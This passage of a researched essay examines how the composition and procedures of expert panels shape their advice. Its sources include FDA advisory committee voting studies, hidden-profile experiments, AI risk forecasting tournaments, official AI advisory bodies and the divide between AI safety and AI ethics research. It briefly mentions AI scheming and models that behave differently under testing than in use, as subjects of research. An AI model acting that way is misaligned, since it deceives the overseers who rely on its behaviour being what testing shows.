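*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that different ideas of diversity often rest on different reasons, and that confusing them leads to unjustified conclusions. At least four kinds of diversity matter when a leader chooses advisers.

Choosing advisers from different disciplines has the most support. A security researcher and a psychologist are likely to test a model in different ways, as Hong and Page's argument requires. Their methods may also fail in different places, which lowers ρ, the correlation between their errors. The benefit shrinks if both depend on the same company's data. Hong and Page also acknowledge that people who represent a problem differently may struggle to understand each other's solutions.

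The main argument for variety of viewpoint, such as a mix of people who expect AI to be very dangerous and people who don't, comes from the mathematics of averages. Optimists and pessimists may make errors in opposite directions, which partly cancel when their estimates are averaged. But inviting someone only because their opinion is extreme can add more error than it removes, as with the adviser who said 0. Two people with opposite opinions may also run the same tests, and then Hong and Page's argument doesn't apply to them.

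If every adviser's income depends on a product's release, they may all underestimate its risks, and adding more such advisers won't remove the bias. This is a good reason to include people with nothing to gain from the release, but a weaker reason to add a rival company's employee, because opposite biases cancel only if they are about the same size. Hong and Page's model doesn't cover this case, since everyone in it wants the same thing.

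None of the equations include demographic variety. As with transient diversity, it helps only where it comes with differences in what people know or how they work. Hong and Page find that link plausible, but they warn that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust. Grim and colleagues add that the simulation can't show whether more women in science would lead to more discoveries. Fairness and other reasons for demographic variety don't depend on this argument. A company that needs a particular kind of knowledge can also look for it directly, for example by finding a tester who speaks Turkish if nobody has tested the model in Turkish.

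## What studies of expert panels found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs and medical devices companies may sell. For the hardest cases, it consults an advisory committee of outsiders, including doctors, statisticians and representatives of patients and consumers. They usually meet for a day, question the company and the FDA's staff, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. Because the FDA publishes transcripts, researchers can test ideas about expert panels against what members said and how they voted.

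Advisory committee votes don't bind the FDA, but *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Panos Markou and Tian Heong Chan, reports that the agency follows 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones. When the two sides disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. A panel's warning can therefore reach a regulator without changing its decision. Most approvals that followed a negative vote came without a second meeting of the advisers.

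### Financial ties and members' roles

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings on drugs between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If a member with no ties has a 60% chance of voting for the company, these ratios correspond to chances of about 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

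A company may recruit advisers who already think well of its drugs, so these figures don't show that money changed anybody's mind. The pattern also depends on how researchers define a tie. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, and a negative link under a broader one. They found stronger evidence that votes depended on members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise.

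Excluding everyone with a tie would also deprive panels of some expertise. Markou and Chan found that discussions were broader when members had larger financial conflicts. They attribute this to the FDA making exceptions to its rules for people with unusually deep knowledge. An AI regulator faces the same problem if many of the people who understand the newest models have worked for the companies that make them.

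Members' roles affect their votes too. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021), Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs. Other things being equal, consumer representatives were about nine percentage points less likely than other members to vote yes, and patient representatives were about five points more likely. According to their statistical model, a consumer representative votes yes only when at least 67% sure that yes is the right answer, while a patient representative needs to be only 49% sure.

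Both standards can be reasonable, since a patient with no other treatment may accept a risk that a healthy consumer would refuse. But the FDA could change some close votes by changing how many patient and consumer representatives it invites. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has also paid less attention to these representatives' conflicts of interest than to the scientists'. Some of these representatives are active in organisations that receive money from drug companies.

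### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chairman called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Vioxx later became one of the best-known drugs withdrawn from the market for safety reasons.

In August 2007 the FDA told all its committees to vote simultaneously, usually by pressing electronic buttons, and to explain their votes afterwards. It wanted to prevent later voters from following earlier ones. In Newham and Midjord's data, which run from 1996 to 2014, unanimous votes fell from 48% of questions to 29% after the change. Markou and Chan found a fall from 45% to 26% in 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. After they adjusted for differences in the products, the questions and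 the members, the later figure was 32%.

Newham and Midjord attribute the change to copying. In their model, every member forms a private judgement, which is wrong about 20% of the time. Some members vote on that judgement alone, while others also consider the votes they have heard. Members can't copy when they vote simultaneously, so those votes help the researchers estimate how much copying went on before.

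They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only 9% of the votes cast one after another were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. The share of herd votes is much lower because members who listen to their colleagues usually agree with them anyway.

Temporary members were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% compared with 38%). That is unfortunate, because the FDA often brings in temporary members for their specific expertise. If an AI regulator invites a specialist to a single meeting, that specialist may likewise be the only person there who understands a danger and the one most inclined to defer.

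Markou and Chan think copying is only part of the explanation. A member who expects to hear others' votes and reasons before voting can stay quiet during the discussion and pick up information later, whereas one who votes at the same time as everyone else has to draw it out beforehand.

To test this, they used software that places words with similar meanings close together, then measured how widely each meeting's words were spread. The spread increased after 2007. The share of questions that mentioned another voting member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking times became more equal. In their analysis, the broader discussions account for about half of the fall in unanimity.

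The two studies offer partly competing explanations for the same change. Newham and Midjord's model does not account for changes in the discussion, so it may count some agreement as copying when it came from narrower debate. A weakness of Markou and Chan's measure is that a discussion can cover more subjects without bringing out anything relevant to the decision.

A smaller study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, looked at one panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. This result doesn't fit either account well, and simple copying would produce the opposite pattern. However, the study left out unanimous votes, where copying might have been strongest.

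### Whether the recommendations got better

Less agreement is an improvement only if the committees also made better recommendations, so Markou and Chan followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as an error if the drug later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, or if the FDA later required a new or stronger boxed warning, its most serious label for dangerous side effects.

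| What happened after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. They recommended 67% of the drugs they evaluated before the change and 72% afterwards.

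However, the older drugs had been on sale longer, so there had been more time for problems to emerge. When Markou and Chan adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings remained statistically significant. They estimated that the rate of these warnings fell by 94%, which seems too large a drop for a voting rule alone to have caused. Their estimate for stronger warnings suggested an increase, but it was extremely uncertain.

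All the committees switched on the same day, so no group kept the old rule for comparison. The FDA was also tightening its limits on conflicts of interest in those years. Markou and Chan's main results held when they considered only the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks make a gradual trend a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out another change at about the same time.

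Some side effects appear only after years of use, so a later warning doesn't always mean that the committee misjudged the evidence it had. But committee members sometimes anticipate such problems, as when some of those reviewing the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device, objected that a two-year trial was too short to reveal later complications. The device went on sale, severe complications often appeared after about ten years, and nearly 40% of patients chose to have the band removed.

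The data also cover only one kind of error. If a committee advises against a good drug, the FDA usually rejects it, patients never take it, and nobody finds out that it was good. The same would be true of an AI model that a regulator kept off the market.

There is far more evidence that a panel's membership or procedure changes its conclusions than that it makes them more accurate. The main reason is that researchers can detect a change from votes alone, but to measure accuracy they need to know the right answer, and a rejection usually prevents them from learning it. Newham and Midjord also conclude that simultaneous voting is more accurate, especially when members have poor information, but they calculated this from their model and did not observe it.

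*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used a model to estimate the accuracy of 15 FDA committees between 2007 and 2020. Software scored the company's and the FDA's answers to committee members as evidence for or against approval. The researchers used those scores and the members' votes to estimate how much each committee learned and how its members weighed the harm of approving a bad product against the harm of rejecting a good one.

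The estimated chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven committees and below 50% for four. The four weakest were very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. Almost all of their shortfall came from how their members weighed approving a bad product against rejecting a good one, and very little came from worse information. Two panels advising on AI could likewise read the same test results and give opposite advice because one worries more about harm and the other about delay. Better evidence would not necessarily lead them to agree.

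Canen and Iaryczower then simulated changes to the committees. Cutting the time for questions usually made recommendations much less accurate. Replacing the members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions helped some committees but not others. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they don't support the idea that one type of expert is best for every panel.

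### Facts that only one member knows

In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide in advance which answer is right. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the remaining points were neutral.

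In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83% chose A. In the other 38 groups, the experimenters divided up the information. In one version, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. B therefore looked better to each student, although the four together had all the facts that favoured A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

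The students could talk freely and knew that their colleagues might have different information, but only 18% of these 38 groups chose A. Every group that did included at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion. In the version that made B look best, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% after it.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each member has a 25% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know, a fact that only one member knows has a 25% chance of coming up. For a fact that all four know, the chance is

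1 − (1 − 0.25)^4 = 68%

People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, the students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before but had learned little about its bad points.

Later experiments have repeatedly found the same problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Paying people doesn't seem to solve it. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups of volunteers chose a worse option despite having a financial incentive to find the best one.

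Sharing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people some of the facts, then the record of a group discussion that included all of them. The readers still hardly ever found the right answer. Their first impression affected how they judged the new information, so they discounted facts they had been given.

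Choosing people who disagree helps. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) describes an experiment in which 135 groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline. All 19 fully informed groups picked the best candidate, compared with 40 of the 116 groups with a hidden profile (35%). The experimenters had assembled the groups based on preferences the students gave beforehand. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate almost never picked the best one. Groups whose members disagreed picked the best one significantly more often, even when none of them had preferred that candidate at the start.

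This is some of the best evidence that a group's composition can improve its accuracy, because the experimenters chose who sat with whom and knew the right answer. However, the assignment was not completely random, because they could not control how many students would prefer the best candidate. Stasser and Titus had also divided initial support between candidates B and C, and it did not help. Unlike most real panels, the students in the pilot experiment knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that their group had all the information needed to identify that person.

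Mojzisch reports in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* that groups do worse on hidden profiles when members learn each other's preferences at the start. Together with the FDA's experience, this suggests that a panel should first ask each member for evidence the others may not have seen, and discuss opinions later. In the invented company, Ada would describe her long conversations before anyone told Farid whether the model looked safe.

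### AI specialists and superforecasters

Researchers cannot look up the answers to questions about catastrophic AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, therefore compared two groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The groups were 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or biological threats, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over months or a few years.

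*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reported that the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. An official who consulted only the specialists would have heard much higher estimates than one who consulted only the superforecasters.

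The participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams. They had months to argue and could earn money for good forecasts and persuasive explanations, but the two groups' forecasts barely converged. In a smaller project that followed, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

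By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute compared them with the forecasts. The superforecasters and the specialists had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across this result and three benchmark scores, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

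This is weak evidence that the specialists are also right about extinction. All four results reflect the same rapid progress, so they are closer to one test than to four. Someone can predict AI's abilities correctly and still be wrong about whether those abilities will kill people. Across all the questions with known answers, including those not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to how high people put the risk of extinction.

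The specialists may also have differed from the superforecasters before they learned anything about AI, since people who already fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers for a living. The tournament compared existing groups and did not assign anyone to become a specialist. It therefore shows that who is on a panel can greatly affect its estimate, but not which group estimates extinction risk better.

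A longer record would help. In 2025 the institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks several hundred people, including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, for forecasts about AI. As outcomes become known, researchers will be able to measure how accurate each kind of expert is and how often they all make the same mistake. For catastrophes, they will still have to assume that someone who forecasts ordinary events well can also forecast extreme ones.

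### Who sits on the official AI panels

Three official bodies now bring outside scientists together to advise governments on AI, and their rules for membership differ.

The EU's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, can have up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The AI Act requires them to have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and to be independent of any company that provides AI systems. The Commission chooses them and must ensure a fair balance of genders and countries. When it advertised the positions, it asked for knowledge of subjects such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. These criteria suit a panel that has to judge technical evidence, but they may leave it with few people who study how institutions or users behave.

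The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules produce a much wider spread of countries than the EU's rules do. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. That objection concerns the UN's authority more than the members' competence, but a government that rejects a panel's authority is less likely to act on its warnings.

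The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Some sat on an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The governments nominated the panel members, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full control over its content. Company employees were among the outside reviewers, so the writers could learn from their inside knowledge without giving them the final say.

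The three bodies' rules mainly concern independence, nationality and expertise. The FDA studies give some reason to care about independence, because members with exclusive ties to a company voted in its favor more often. There is much less evidence that including many nationalities makes technical advice more accurate, although it may help a panel notice harms in places it would otherwise overlook, and it may make more governments willing to listen. Members chosen under these rules may still make the same mistakes, because people from 30 countries may rely on the same companies' test results. An official who treats the three bodies as separate sources should check how many people belong to more than one.

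When its experts disagree, the *International AI Safety Report* describes the range of opinion instead of settling the matter by a vote. For example, the first edition reported that some experts considered it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

Reporting the differing views is better than writing a compromise sentence that hides the dispute. But a minister who reads them can't tell whether the experts are evenly divided or only a few hold one of the views. The writers could fix this by collecting private estimates from the experts before drafting begins, then publishing the spread.

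## How divided the researchers who study AI harms are

Officials who want outside advice on AI harms can turn to two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, whose members seldom write papers together. The two focus on different dangers, so an official who listens to only one may never hear what the other has found.

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, especially as they become more capable. AI ethics researchers study how AI affects people and societies, and who bears the harm. If a company uses an AI model to sort job applications, an ethics researcher might check whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. A safety researcher might check whether the model has learned to do well in the company's tests but behaves differently in use.

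### Where the communities came from and what divides them

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

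They also describe each side's main complaint about the other. Ethics researchers object that work on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised people. Safety researchers object that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The first complaint holds only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. The second does not apply to all ethics research, since some of it, such as work on the trade-off between a model's fairness and its accuracy, is highly mathematical.

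The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics isn't clear from their names. The simplest definition of AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most of AI ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

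Safety research developed largely outside universities. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described how its community formed and spread its ideas through online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. According to a summary of the project from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, this ensures that they will keep influencing debates about AI. Ethics researchers created their own meeting places, including the AIES and FAccT conferences, which both began in 2018.

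### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the division by studying co-authors. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper received a score:

safety score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

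A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller call a paper pure safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores in between. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers.

They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and linked any two who had co-written a paper. They dropped authors with only one paper in the collection because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 were mixed.

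In the network, 83.1% of links joined two people from the same field, a share called homophily. If authors had ignored fields when choosing their co-authors, it would have been about 51%. The links between the fields also depended heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%.

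Roytburg and Miller then removed the 100 best-connected authors. Homophily rose to 85.8%, and the share of paths that ran through the top 1% fell to zero. They conclude that exchange between the fields is extremely fragile because it depends on a few brokers.

### How well the method holds up

The evidence for fragility is weaker than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller repeated the analysis after randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, and the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the 58.0% in the real network therefore reflects a few people having many co-authors, whatever their field. After 100 removals, the top 1% carried no paths in either network, but the top 5% still carried 81.8% in the real one. The drop to zero shows that the biggest brokers were gone, but it is much weaker evidence that the two fields were disconnected. A better test would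 count the pairs of authors no longer connected by any path.

The distances between authors are also mixed evidence on how divided the researchers are. The table shows the share of author pairs who are connected through a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
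| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, a safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected than two ethics authors, because ethics authors are also sparsely connected to each other. The two fields are still divided at that distance, since fewer mixed pairs are connected than the 21.5% expected if authors were labeled at random. By seven steps, pairs within a field and pairs across fields no longer differ significantly in how often they are connected.

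The 83.1% is harder to interpret, because half of the authors in the network are mixed. The published rates offer a clue. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every link between the fields, there must then be about 2.8 links within safety (0.735 / 0.265) and 2.1 within ethics (0.682 / 0.318), so

homophily = (2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) = 83%

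This matches the published figure and leaves no room for links to a third, mixed group, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left mixed authors out of the count or assigned each of them to a side. Under their labelling rule, a joint paper counts towards both authors' scores, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written one together. Leaving mixed authors out would therefore give a homophily of 100%, not 83.1%. They probably assigned mixed authors to the field they leaned towards. If so, many of the people behind the 83.1% have worked on both subjects, and "four in five collaborations stay within one field" exaggerates the separation.

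Joint papers also make co-authors look more alike than they are. If a researcher wrote one of her two papers with a colleague, roughly half of her score comes from that paper. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people chose co-authors at random, and shuffling the labels can't show how much.

Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids this problem. It links papers that share an author, and labels each paper only by its own keywords. Its homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. This is better evidence of a divide, though part of the homophily exists because researchers specialise.

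The keywords also cause errors. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validating its results may count as mixed. The language model helped decide which papers to include, but the labels still depend on the keywords.

The study also leaves out preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. This matters more for safety, where a lot of work appears first on websites and forums, and the people who never submit to conferences may be the most isolated. Finally, co-authorship misses other kinds of contact, since a safety researcher could read ethics papers every week and never write one with an ethicist.

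### Who mentions whom

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) searched the text of AI ethics and AI safety papers for contact between the two fields. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers from AIES and FAccT and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it discussed the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

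The study found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Adding the papers that mentioned it only in passing brings the "disengaged" share to 95.4% of all papers. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Papers that attacked the other field's approach made up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

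Many disengaged papers presumably had no reason to mention the other field. A paper on making image recognition robust to noise can be complete without discussing discrimination. The scores were also difficult to assign. The two researchers' ratings of 272 papers agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings. Still, the result is consistent with the co-authorship study's, even though this study includes preprints and measures reading more directly.

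Researchers in the two fields often work on the same problems under different names. Both groups try to explain how models reach their decisions, worry that popular tests don't measure what they are supposed to, and study malicious use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also point to problems that concern both fields. For example, some methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups. Researchers in either field might miss this if they tested only for their own kind of harm.

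Another such problem is that many AI systems built from the same components could fail together. Of the papers that seriously engaged with the other field, only six discussed the collective safety of several AI systems. These gaps are the most direct evidence here that the division could cause researchers to overlook a risk, although a subject can also be rare in such papers because specialists cover it well elsewhere.

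### Is the safety community too close-knit?

A different criticism is that safety researchers are too closely connected to each other. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, describes people who share offices, homes and friends in a few cities, mainly San Francisco, Berkeley and London. They also share funders. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the essay discloses.

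The worry is that a few ideas can dominate such a community before outsiders have examined them. One disputed example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences.

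The essay also cites researchers who fear that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language 50 years ago. A small, overlapping group of authors who already worry about powerful AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour and raise a false alarm. Such a close community could also miss a risk if everyone looks for the dangers its leading members expect.

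Safety researchers have a good reason for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. People who know each other can share results and find collaborators much faster.

The field's closeness also has a historical defence. Until recently, most academics regarded research on extreme risks from AI as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. According to Transformer, the field worked almost alone for close to a decade. Its members trained each other, found their own funders and published on their own forums, so the subject survived until other computer scientists took it up. That resembles transient diversity, in which a minority keeps testing an idea that others have dropped. But nobody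 can say whether the subject would have survived without such a close community, and closeness can preserve bad ideas just as well. The history is a reason to protect unpopular research, but it doesn't show that a field with plenty of money and applicants should stay closed.

An obvious way to check a close community's work is to have outsiders test its results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight rules for safety papers. For example, researchers would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim, and publish critical reviews alongside the paper. They could withhold dangerous details if they listed what they withheld and explained why.

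In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified them. It is also harsh to expect a paper to cite a replication, since replications usually come after the original paper. Expecting an audit is more reasonable because it could be done before publication. The biomedical studies by Danchev and colleagues also support the proposal, since they found that claims were more likely to replicate when separate teams had supported them.

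### Why researchers don't cross the boundary

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments on whether people become too dependent on AI. The 32 technical researchers in the survey reported working with other disciplines less often than did those who study AI's social effects or its governance.

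The interviews suggest that researchers struggle to work across the safety–ethics divide mainly because they lack access to the right people and knowledge, and less because they disagree about which harms matter. One philosopher said it was hard to find experts in human-centred AI. Several junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged or didn't value studies of people. Another, who worked in a theoretical group, feared that colleagues would dismiss such studies as "woman research".

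Cost also limits research with people. After losing a grant, one interviewee couldn't run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with people, followed by lack of funding. A governance specialist said that the studies AI policy needs did not exist yet. If that is right, regulators may lack evidence about some harms because nobody has collected it, and putting them in touch with more researchers would not provide it.

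Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring together safety and ethics researchers. Its attendees are probably more open to the other side than most researchers, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. The survey may therefore understate both the division and the hostility behind it.

### When people distrust those who disagree with them

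More contact would not help much if each side distrusted what the other said. O'Connor and Weatherall explored that possibility in *Scientific Polarization*, with chronic Lyme disease in mind. Doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each thinks the other's evidence is unreliable.

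Their model is the bandit model from earlier with one change: people put less trust in a colleague's results the more they disagree with that colleague. O'Connor and Weatherall use a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, which here simplifies to

new belief = w × (belief after trusting the result fully) + (1 − w) × old belief

The weight w is 1 − m × d, or zero if that would be negative. Here d is the gap between the two people's beliefs and m is the strength of distrust.

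Suppose option B succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better option and 40% if it is the worse one. Nadia's belief that it is better is 0.6. She tries it ten times, gets seven successes, and raises her belief to 0.88. Omar, who starts at 0.3, would move to 0.68 if he trusted her fully. With m at 2, the gap of 0.3 gives him a w of 0.4, so he moves to

0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.45

Lena starts at 0.2 with a w of only 0.2, and she moves to 0.27. She is now 0.61 away from Nadia, so her w falls to zero and she ignores whatever Nadia reports next. Since she prefers option A, she doesn't collect any evidence about B herself.

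Omar could still change Lena's mind. If eight of Nadia's next ten trials succeed, his belief rises to about 0.52 and he starts trying B. Lena would give some weight to his results, because his belief is much closer to hers than Nadia's is. A person with moderate views can therefore be a more useful messenger than the person with the most evidence.

Everyone in these simulations sees everyone else's results, and all the results are honest. Yet across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the runs ended in permanent disagreement, 40% in agreement on the better option and 10% in agreement on the worse one. These shares depend on the settings they chose, and a run with a single permanent holdout counts as disagreement. Stronger distrust made disagreement more common and left more people with the wrong belief. When m was 1, people always agreed eventually, but on average they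 took two or three times as long as they did without distrust.

Distrust is sometimes sensible, because some evidence comes from people who want to mislead. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that ignoring suspicious sources helps a group that includes biased members. They suggest judging a source by whether its results, rather than its opinions, persistently differ from most other people's. They also suggest asking a neutral group to review disputed evidence, since each side might trust that group more than it trusts the other side.

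Disagreement about one subject can also spread to another. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated people who judge a colleague's reliability by how much they agree with that colleague on two unrelated questions. In one version, half of the group was certain of one answer to the first question and half was certain of the opposite. When the group then split on the second question, people tended to side with their existing camp. The same equations could describe people who distrust anyone from another profession or political party. If AI researchers behaved like this, some might reject good evidence about a new danger because they disagreed with its author about superintelligence.

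Wu has modelled one-way distrust, in which one group ignores the other's evidence while the ignored group learns from everyone. If each group has five people who each run 1,000 trials, the group that ignores the other sees 5,000 results and the ignored group sees 10,000. The ignored group can end up better informed, for the same reasons as the researchers in the earlier model who read everyone's results but kept their own private. But its knowledge may do little good if decision-makers listen only to the group that ignores it.

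It isn't clear which model fits AI research. The 32 papers that attack the other field are consistent with mutual distrust, but they are less than 1% of the total. The interviews suggest that many researchers would use the other side's work if they could find the right people. Researchers who don't mention the other field may distrust it, not know about it, or find it irrelevant to their work. To distinguish these reasons, a study could show both communities the same result, attributed to either a safety laboratory or an ethics institute, and test whether the attribution changed how much people believed it.

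### Too tight within groups or too thin between them

Critics of insularity think members of the safety community are too closely linked to each other, and studies of co-authors and references suggest they have too few links to the ethics community. Both can be true, but they affect warnings differently. Members of a close community may never find a danger because they all look in the same places. With too few links between the communities, one may find a danger and fail to tell the other. Where the communities distrust each other, one may hear the other's warning and discount it.

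The remedies differ as well. Independent checks and separate funders would help a community that is too close-knit. Joint conferences and shared tests, which Roytburg and Miller recommend, would help where communities have too little contact. They would do less to reduce distrust, which may call for a neutral reviewer or a moderate like Omar. Closer contact could also do harm if it leads everyone to study the same few subjects, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that separate lines of research can be valuable. The safest links are probably those that let communities share results and methods while still choosing their own questions.

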